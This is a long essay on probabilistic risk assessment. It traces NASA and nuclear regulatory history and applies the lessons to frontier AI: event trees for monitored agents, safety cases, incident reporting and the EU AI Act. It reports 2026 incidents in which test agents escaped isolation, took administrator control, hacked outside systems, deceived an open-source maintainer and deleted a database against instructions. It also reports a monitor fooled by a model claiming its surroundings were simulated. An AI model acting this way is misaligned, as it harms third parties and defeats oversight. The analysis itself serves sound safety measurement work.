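Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program, and NASA soon tried the method on the Apollo Moon landings. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the attempt, relying largely on the memory of Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer. A General Electric study put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA's head feared that the figure would do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and ended the work. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calls the Apollo estimates "disappointingly low (and suspect)" and says they discouraged the agency from using PRA for about two decades.

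NASA had reason to be suspicious. Six of the seven missions it sent to land on the Moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If each mission's chance of success had been only 5%, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. The study may have described an earlier and worse design, but its figure was far too low for the spacecraft that flew.

NASA relied instead on a form of FMEA that ranked parts by the worst effect their failure could have, without estimating how likely that effect was. This choice determined which data the agency collected. For example, its engineers kept no running-time meters on shuttle components, and one official called such records expensive and "a big bookkeeping problem". IEEE Spectrum describes the result as a Catch-22, in which NASA lacked the data for risk assessment because it didn't believe in the method and so hadn't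 collected them.

In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones argues that awareness of the danger made Apollo's engineers careful, and that without risk analysis the shuttle's designers accepted a crew compartment beside the rockets and no means of escape. His argument is hard to test because the shuttle's tight budget also favored that design.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

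NASA did have to estimate some failure rates for the shuttle, because it planned to launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium, and a presidential directive required a safety review first. The first study noted that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. The committee overseeing the study judged the shuttle's boosters to be more reliable and chose 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 instead. A second study, for the Air Force, found "no quantitative justification at all" for those values and put the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 100. NASA's own 1985 analysis gave a fracture in a booster's case or joints a rating that meant a 1 in 100,000 chance.

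The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, after a booster joint failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle.

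The 24 earlier flights couldn't settle the disagreement. At a loss rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%. By the formula for failure-free tests, the run showed only that the rate was below about 12%. Feynman also considered the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, and he thought that even great care could not bring the rate down to 1 in 1,000. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints had also eroded on several flights, although they were not designed to erode. Managers counted those flights as successes, but Feynman took the erosion as a warning that the failure rate was not tiny.

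Feynman used such records to estimate the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 missions for one engine. He therefore put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, while managers again put it at 1 in 100,000.

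NASA returned to numerical estimates after the accident. Most of the figures in the table come from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and the 1988 estimate comes from IEEE Spectrum.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | First Galileo study | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
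| 1983 | Study based on rocket records | About 1 in 35 |
| 1988 | New Galileo study, launch phase only | 1 in 78, within a factor of 2 |
| 1995 | NASA, main systems only | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | NASA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | NASA, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 1981 to 2011 | Actual record, 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

With only two losses, the 90% interval around the observed loss rate is 1 in 21 to 1 in 380. Every estimate in the table falls inside it except the first, which the committee had adjusted by judgment. The 1983 estimate is also inside the interval, so NASA had a usable figure three years before Challenger.

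Benjamin and colleagues used a later model to reconstruct the risk before each flight, and found that the true risk before Challenger was about five times what even a detailed PRA would have predicted at the time. Most of the gap came from dangers that engineers knew about but underrated. New systems are especially prone to such underestimates. Across 19 families of launch vehicle, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% in the long run. The paper therefore recommends a margin between the calculated risk and the highest risk an agency will accept.

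Flying more did not by itself make the shuttle safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell in steps after the accidents, when engineers fixed the causes. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris hit the shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the total risk rose by about 80%.

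At NASA, PRA meets the definition of an adopted method. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how PRA came to support shuttle flight readiness reviews and decisions during flights. NASA has also set numerical safety limits for crewed missions to the International Space Station.

### The reactor study that the regulator disowned

Reactor engineers at first based their case for safety on design. They chose the accidents a plant had to survive and built barriers against them, the last of which was a containment building. In 1957 a government study, WASH-740, estimated that an accident that defeated every barrier could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to answer that the probability was "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor-year.

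In 1965 the commission had others calculate the probability of a major accident. One contractor estimated one accident in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The two differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the staff considered them useless. A year later, experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. Nobody could then claim that the worst accident would harm no one, so the case for safety came to depend on such an accident being improbable.

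Shared causes of failure made very low failure probabilities hard to demonstrate. In a dispute over how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it had to, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Five independent safeguards that each failed once in 1,000 demands would all fail together about that rarely. But a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Outside experts put the probability of a failed shutdown between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

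In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do the calculation properly. Some officials wanted a tool for regulation, while others wanted to bury WASH-740. Wellock quotes one commissioner as saying he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. Rasmussen's team combined event trees and fault trees to model a whole reactor. Their draft report, WASH-1400, put the probability of a serious accident at one in 17,000, about 60 times the figure officials had long repeated. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes rather than the dramatic failures designers had planned for.

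The executive summary of the final report of October 1975 gave a more comforting picture. In its press release, the newly formed NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel praised the method and called event trees and fault trees the best tools available, given enough data. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found the error bounds around them "greatly understated".

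The NRC accepted these findings in its policy statement of January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Its staff nevertheless read the statement as a broader rejection. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* reports that a later director of reactor regulation recalled "a chilling effect". The staff had not relied on the study much anyway. Their survey in December 1978 found that it had played a substantive part in only a few licensing decisions, and that just three uses of it needed another look.

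On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island suffered the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The accident resulted from a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which WASH-1400 had named as important risks. The commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman described PRA as important to licensing and to setting inspection priorities.

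The regulator later required an evaluation of every plant, though many operators had already started. It also set goals of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation and no more than a 1 in 100 chance that the containment then fails. Rasmussen's draft estimate of one in 17,000, which caused alarm in 1974, would meet the first goal. Multiplying the two goals gives one in a million, the figure experts gave when polled in 1957, but operators now have to show how their plants reach it.

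### Accidents, regulators or data

Better data can't explain the timing of either change. The record of solid-fuel rockets was available before Challenger, but the committee for the first Galileo study disregarded it. WASH-1400 existed before Three Mile Island, and reactor data did not improve much in the ten weeks between the NRC's statement and the accident. Data had mattered earlier, when Rasmussen had more operating experience to draw on, as well as faster computers, than the contractors of 1965.

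Outside authorities had also asked for numbers before both accidents. The directive on plutonium launches required NASA to produce estimates, and its managers supplied a figure based on their own judgment. The Atomic Energy Commission came under pressure from a court ruling and the Environmental Protection Agency to justify its claims. These demands led to studies, but no decisions depended on them.

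The accidents better explain why both fields adopted probabilistic risk assessment. They weakened confidence in the existing approach, and in nuclear power they supported the study's less comforting findings. But accidents alone are not enough, since aviation has had many and its software standard still assigns no failure rate. In both spaceflight and nuclear power, engineers had developed a method before the accident, and an agency with authority over the design made it routine afterwards. This explanation also rests on only two cases, both included because the method was eventually adopted in them.

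NASA needed the shuttle to look as safe as an airliner to keep its funding, and the Atomic Energy Commission needed reactors to look safe to the public. A high estimated probability of failure threatened these programs in a way that a list of failure modes did not. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which it replaced as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no duty to promote nuclear power, so its analysts could use PRA to find weak points in a plant without having to prove that the plant was safe.

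### How frontier developers state risk

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will judge new models, and system cards that report the results at release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes such policies as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". The NRC, by contrast, gives nuclear plant operators a number for acceptable risk.

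OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks. The 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability and defines its "High" and "Critical" levels without probabilities. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

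The California law also sets no numerical threshold for the probability of a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" risk to cover both these catastrophic risks and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

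A capability level describes only one branch of an event tree, what a model could help someone do. The risk also depends on how many people try, how often the safeguards stop them and how often an attempt that gets through succeeds. If two models are both rated "High" and have the same users, but one's safeguards fail 1 time in 10 and the other's fail 1 time in 10,000, the first model is a thousand times more dangerous.

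Developers also describe risk in words. Anthropic, for example, has called the risk of sabotage by one of its models very low but not negligible. Two readers may both agree with that statement, though one takes it to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. NASA's 1985 analysis called a booster fracture "remote", but a separate table defined that rating as 1 in 100,000, so Feynman could check it against the launch record.

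### A proposal for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want developers to state the likelihood and severity of each risk. They write that the AI field has failed to carry out quantified risk assessments that match its systems' potential impact.

The assessors first list the system's characteristics, including its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and look for hazards under each heading. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society. Using test results and reasoning about the system's design, they choose a band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity, each about a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which a developer can compare with any limit it has set.

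The bands are wide because the usual method doesn't carry over to AI. It divides a system into parts with known failure rates, such as the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid, and nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not list. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a controller that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

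An event tree for an AI agent shows how the bands combine. Suppose an agent sometimes attempts an action it isn't permitted to take. A second model monitors the agent, and limits on the agent's access should stop whatever the monitor misses. The bands below are invented.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a forbidden action | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Monitor misses the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
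| Access limits fail to stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three happen | 1 in 100 million tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Harmful actions in 10 million tasks a year | 0.1 | 100 |

Each step is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the result is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. If the company's limit is one harmful action a year, the agent may stay well below it or exceed it a hundredfold. Whoever sets a numerical threshold therefore has to specify which end of the range to compare with it. NASA's experience suggests using the high end, or adding a margin, because engineers tend to leave out risks they don't yet understand.

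The shared cause is also easy to find here. If the monitor is a copy of the agent's model, a web page that misleads one will probably mislead the other. In the worst case the monitor catches nothing, and the high end rises to 1,000 harmful actions a year.

### Whether a rough number is better than a word

Critics of such estimates can point out that no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe, so there is no failure rate to start from, whereas NASA had 2,900 rocket flights. People who want to misuse a model will also look for its weakest safeguard, and once someone finds a way past it, others can copy the method. The safeguard's failure rate then jumps from nearly zero to nearly one, which could not be predicted by averaging past attempts.

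A numerical risk estimate can also create unwarranted confidence. General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion looked like the result of careful engineering, and the WASH-1400 summary gave readers a better opinion of reactors than the study supported. An AI developer might reassure regulators more by publishing "1 in 10 million" than by honestly saying "we don't know".

Both histories support this objection, but they also show how people corrected the numbers. Because WASH-1400 printed its error bounds, the Lewis panel could say they were too narrow. Feynman could work out that a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure meant launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one, and he could compare that with the rockets' record. If the claim had only been "acceptably safe", neither would have had much to check, and the people who made it would have had no specific error to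 explain.

This reply is weaker for the final figure than for the steps that lead to it. The dispute over failed shutdowns led the Atomic Energy Commission's staff to set a goal of 10⁻⁷ per year for each type of major reactor accident, and Wellock notes that confirming that reactors met it would have taken generations of operating experience. An estimate of one AI catastrophe in 10,000 years would be just as hard to check. But a company can count how often its agent attempts something forbidden and how often the monitor detects it. Near misses are also data, and the eroded seals should have been treated as such. Incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents have supplied some data for AI.

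Giving estimates as orders of magnitude also partly addresses the worry about false precision. A range such as "between 0.1 and 100 a year" is clearly not an exact result, and it shows which step to measure next. The objection about deliberate misuse still applies, and for that branch of the tree a developer can do little more than state an assumption and revise it when someone gets past the safeguards.

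### What a safety case would have to measure

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and OpenAI called for safety cases for AI in September 2026. A developer that claims its safeguards are good enough needs evidence of how often they fail, even if the safety case doesn't state a probability. The agent in the example shows how much evidence is needed.

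Suppose the company has to argue that harmful actions will not exceed one a year. It can start by running the agent on 29,956 tasks drawn from real use. If the agent attempts nothing forbidden, the company can claim with 95% confidence that attempts occur on fewer than 1 task in 10,000. This lowers the high end of the estimate from 100 harmful actions a year to 10.

The company can then test the monitor by planting forbidden actions for it to find. If it catches all 299 planted actions, the company can claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100, and the high end of its estimate falls to one a year. The planted actions have to resemble the ones a real agent would attempt, and showing this is harder than counting how many the monitor catches.

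The argument still depends on the monitor and the access limits failing independently. If 1 attempt in 20 disables both at once, for instance because the agent has obtained an administrator's password, the high end rises back to about 50 a year. So the company also has to test the safeguards together, with attempts designed to defeat both.

A safety case for a training run is also difficult to make because training changes the model. A test in the first week is weak evidence about the model in the sixth, which may be more capable and better at recognising a test. The developer would have to repeat the measurements at intervals on saved copies of the model, and decide before the run starts which result would require stopping it.

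## Incident reports that lack a count of runs

Some of the evidence for a safety case can come from past failures. Engineers collect it with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). In 2026, AI agents under test attacked real outside systems several times, and the organisations running the tests published long accounts of the causes. Few of those accounts contain the figures needed to calculate a failure rate or check whether a repair worked.

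### How FRACAS works

Under FRACAS, staff log each failure along with the system's version and exposure. Engineers find the cause and fix it. Staff keep logging, and the case stays open until the failure rate is lower than it was before the fix.

Suppose the airline's agent sometimes pays a refund twice. In the month after a storm, it handles 15,000 refund claims and pays 45 of them twice. Engineers find that the agent repeats a payment when the payment system is slow to respond, and they change its instructions. The next month the agent handles 5,000 claims and pays 15 of them twice. The failure rate is 0.3% in both months, so there is no sign that the repair had any effect, even though the number of double payments fell by two thirds.

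Engineers would have found the cause from a list of the 60 double payments, but they would also have needed the number of claims to see that the repair had failed.

Pan and colleagues describe a statistical model of AI system failures that includes the AI model's version, the tools and the memory settings, so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after each change. Their log links every task to the permissions checked, any human intervention and any effect outside the system. They would treat each update a system makes to itself as a repair that needs the same comparison.

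### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded in its incident report that this was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

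OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case in September.

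The third set of incidents occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations in late July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

| Report | Number of runs | Test conditions | Severity | Result after repair |
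|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | None in the report's introduction | Isolated from the internet, production safeguards off | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems compromised | A plan of action, with no test result in the introduction |
| Anthropic, July | 6 of 141,006 | Connected to the internet by mistake, production safeguards off | Three organisations' systems entered | Planned changes only |
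| Anthropic, September | 7, after a search of about 481 million transcripts | As in July | A fourth incident, no worse than the others | Harmful actions in 82% of simulated runs for one model and in 31% and 33% for two newer ones |
| AISI, August | 10 of 122 | Internet access allowed, misuse filters off | No real-world harm found | Planned changes only |

OpenAI had several warnings, and its timeline shows that an unchecked repair can leave other weaknesses in place. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal software service, and staff decided to let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations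 on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness in the same service.

OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders didn't at first grasp the significance of agents exchanging messages through the service. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a blog post on the report, argues that the signs were not well hidden, since the models probed their surroundings increasingly often during training. With FRACAS, staff would have recorded these warnings in one log and would have had to show that such attempts had become rarer before closing the case. One day of testing would not have been enough to show this.

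### Ten runs in 122

AISI published both numbers needed to calculate a failure rate. Agents took unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and equally likely to fail this way, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The runs involved seven different models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs.

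| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of models, just as the retailer's average score depended on its mix of requests. If every run had used Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been closer to 21%.

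The instructions also varied, because in some runs the prompt mistakenly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible, although some agents broke them even when their instructions were correct.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and reused them. AISI's post doesn't include the number of runs affected. In the most extreme case, one Mythos 5 run could have started the activity and the other eight only followed it. Without those eight, 1 of 35 Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong by itself, the same rate as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's data would no longer suggest that Mythos 5 was worse.

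A milder adjustment is to assume that clustering doubled the variance, as it did for Waymo's monthly disengagements. The interval for all 122 runs then widens to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

AISI measured the 8.2% rate after switching off the developers' misuse filters, opening the internet connection and setting the agents a hacking task. The public can't buy the models in that configuration, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would take an unsanctioned action. In operational profile terms, the test covered one kind of demand that is rare in ordinary use. To illustrate with invented inputs, if 1 in 10,000 real tasks resembled the test and the filters missed 1 in 100 attempts, an unsanctioned action would get through on about 1 task in 12 million. AISI's test measured neither the share of such tasks nor the filters' miss rate.

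### What to divide by

A failure rate can also be calculated from Anthropic's July report, which gave six failures in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500 (0.004%). By September the company had found seven such failures after searching about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, although the company had found one more failure.

Anthropic made the September search broad to check that it had missed nothing serious. The search included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, so its total is a poor measure of exposure. The July total is better, because Anthropic chose runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. But the failure rate depends on how many of those runs actually had a live connection. If only 600 did, the rate was 1%.

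The number of failures is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. When the company later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Searches that rely on AI may therefore miss some failures.

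Readers also cannot compare Anthropic's rate with AISI's, because the two organisations define failure differently. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, while AISI counted runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action, even if the action failed. The attempt in AISI's most serious case failed, so that case might not count under Anthropic's definition.

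A count of actions doesn't show how many runs there were. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account of the attack and gets 17,613 agent actions. Those actions could have come from a few long runs or from hundreds of short ones.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect public reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event into one record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. AI-generated text in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack as an incident with economic and reputational harm.

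*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection that covers only agents and similar systems. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press, then merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and details such as how the failure began and how independently the agent was acting. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers.

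The registry reveals causes of failure that tests leave out. In 92 records, nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the information an agent reads. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database when nobody is attacking it.

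But the registry can't show how often agents fail. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest source, a security research website, and to 40% without the ten largest. The share depends on who publishes, since researchers mostly report weaknesses they have found before anyone is hurt.

The same problem can make autonomy look more dangerous than the evidence shows. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about AI assistants and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, most of the assistant records came from researchers looking for weaknesses, while more than half of the autonomous agent records came from failures or attacks in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents.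 Autonomous agents may still be more dangerous, but finding out would require a count of their tasks.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise against using the registry to rank vendors or estimate risk. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. They write that people seldom report controls that worked, and 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether a control held. An engineer therefore can't use the registry to estimate how often a control fails.

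NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a similar collection for aviation. It takes voluntary, confidential reports and combines those about the same event. NASA warns that the reports can't show the total number of incidents or a reliable trend. Confidentiality lets people report mistakes that would otherwise never become public, whereas the AI registry depends on what someone has already published.

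Aviation's confidential reports help explain why things go wrong. They don't need to include the amount of flying, because separate accident counts and records of hours flown show how often things go wrong. For AI agents, the public has only something like the confidential reports.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability researchers need better measurement more than another classification of failures. They propose a repository that stores each failure with the system's exposure, software versions, tools and permissions. Engineers could then use the same model for agents that Pan and colleagues used for driverless cars. They add a four-level classification of AI failures themselves, but don't claim to estimate failure rates from incident reports.

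### Why developers seldom publish totals

A developer whose model has entered another company's systems may face legal claims. Claimants could use a published failure rate as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Lawyers may prefer a vague account because it is harder to use this way.

Companies might also treat the number of runs as a trade secret, because it reveals how heavily they test their models. Secrecy can't fully explain the missing counts, since Anthropic published totals for both of its searches. It withheld most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, but publishing a total wouldn't identify them.

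Reputation is probably a bigger obstacle. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible in the registry. A company that searches 141,006 runs and reports three incidents therefore looks worse than one that never searches. Publishing run counts would reduce this disadvantage only if competitors published theirs too.

No rule required any of these organisations to publish its number of runs. Even a duty to report incidents would not fill this gap unless it also required organisations to report how much their systems were used, which the US order on driverless-car crashes does not. Such duties can also distort the record, and the organisers of a public database of security breaches warn that disclosure laws skew which breaches appear in it.

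AISI, which does not sell models, published the clearest rate. That fits the explanation based on incentives, but AISI also had an easier job because it had to review 122 runs of one evaluation, while Anthropic had to search records from many different tests.

### What changed afterwards

AISI is tightening its control of internet access, introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI's plan covers network security, monitoring, training and incident response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now looks more closely at agents' written reasoning, the tools they access and the actions they take. The monitoring in these fixes could supply data for a failure rate, but installing it does not measure whether agents misbehave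 less often.

The blog post on OpenAI's report also raises the concern that the company is suppressing visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause, and describing the problem as solved. A lower failure rate on the tests that exposed the problem wouldn't show that the cause was fixed, because the model might have learned to behave well only on those tests. Engineers would also need to measure the failure rate on tasks that weren't used in the repair.

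Anthropic did the most to measure the result. It built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. If each percentage is based on the 150 runs Anthropic mentions, the difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be due to chance.

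However, Mythos 5 did unusually badly on this test, and the newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Those two older models took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had caused two of the real incidents. Their rates may be lower than Mythos 5's simply because they were less capable of causing harm.

Anthropic warns against treating these figures as rates in real use. The exercise used an AI system to try to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

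A better test of a repair changes one thing at a time. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate barrier. Anthropic then scored how far each version explained away inconvenient evidence, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The copy with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. FRACAS requires this kind of comparison, although the result here is a score rather than a failure rate.

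Anthropic had faced a similar choice before it released Mythos 5, when it trained one version with some of these exercises and one without them. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, and the test results weren't precise enough to outweigh that preference, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

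Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through the filters it uses for customers, and the filters would have blocked all three. This is weak evidence that the filters are reliable, because a filter that catches only 37% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

The company has made its simulated scenarios a standard part of testing before a model's release, but they count as adopted only if a bad result can delay that release.

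AISI could check its repairs with a few dozen runs. If the failure rate were still 8.2%, 36 independent runs in a row without an unsanctioned action would happen less than 5% of the time. If the original rate was really 4.5%, the low end of the interval, AISI would need 66 such runs. It would have to use the same mix of models, remove anything earlier agents had left behind, and count the attempts that its new controls block. Otherwise, a lack of unsanctioned actions might show only that the agents could no longer reach the internet.

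## The EU AI Act and the standards it waits for

AI developers can leave the number of runs out of their incident reports, but the European Union's AI Act requires some companies to give their customers performance figures, though the companies can choose the measure. The EU is relying on technical standards to specify how to measure performance, and most of those standards aren't finished.

The Act became law in 2024 and sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery.

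### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against anything that disrupts performance.

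Article 15 contains no numbers and names no metric. According to Recital 74, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no date for them.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* also mentions EU law on measuring instruments, which does fix a measure. Under that law, a petrol pump may misstate the volume it delivers by at most 0.5%. Regulators could set that limit because the litre has an agreed definition.

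Article 9 of the Act comes closer to reliability engineering. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so a provider can't choose a threshold after seeing the results. But providers still pick the metrics and thresholds themselves, as long as both are appropriate to the system's purpose.

### What a provider could declare

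Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into suitable and unsuitable. It tests the software on 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable candidates, and gets these results.

| Candidates | Software accepts | Software rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suitable | 60 | 40 |
| 900 unsuitable | 10 | 890 |

The software sorts 950 of 1,000 applications correctly, so the provider declares an accuracy of 95% and defines accuracy as the share of applications sorted correctly. This meets the duty to declare a level and a metric. Yet the software rejects 40% of suitable candidates. Only 10% of these applicants are suitable, so a program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. For an employer with half its applicants suitable, the software's error rate would rise from 5% to about 21%.

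Article 15 also doesn't require the provider to state how uncertain its figures are. With only 100 suitable candidates in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the share rejected runs from about 31% to 50%.

A regulator could still object that such software isn't appropriate for hiring. It would have to base that argument on the state of the art, and the provider could reply that competing products are no better. Neither side would have an agreed figure to cite.

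### How a standard becomes a test

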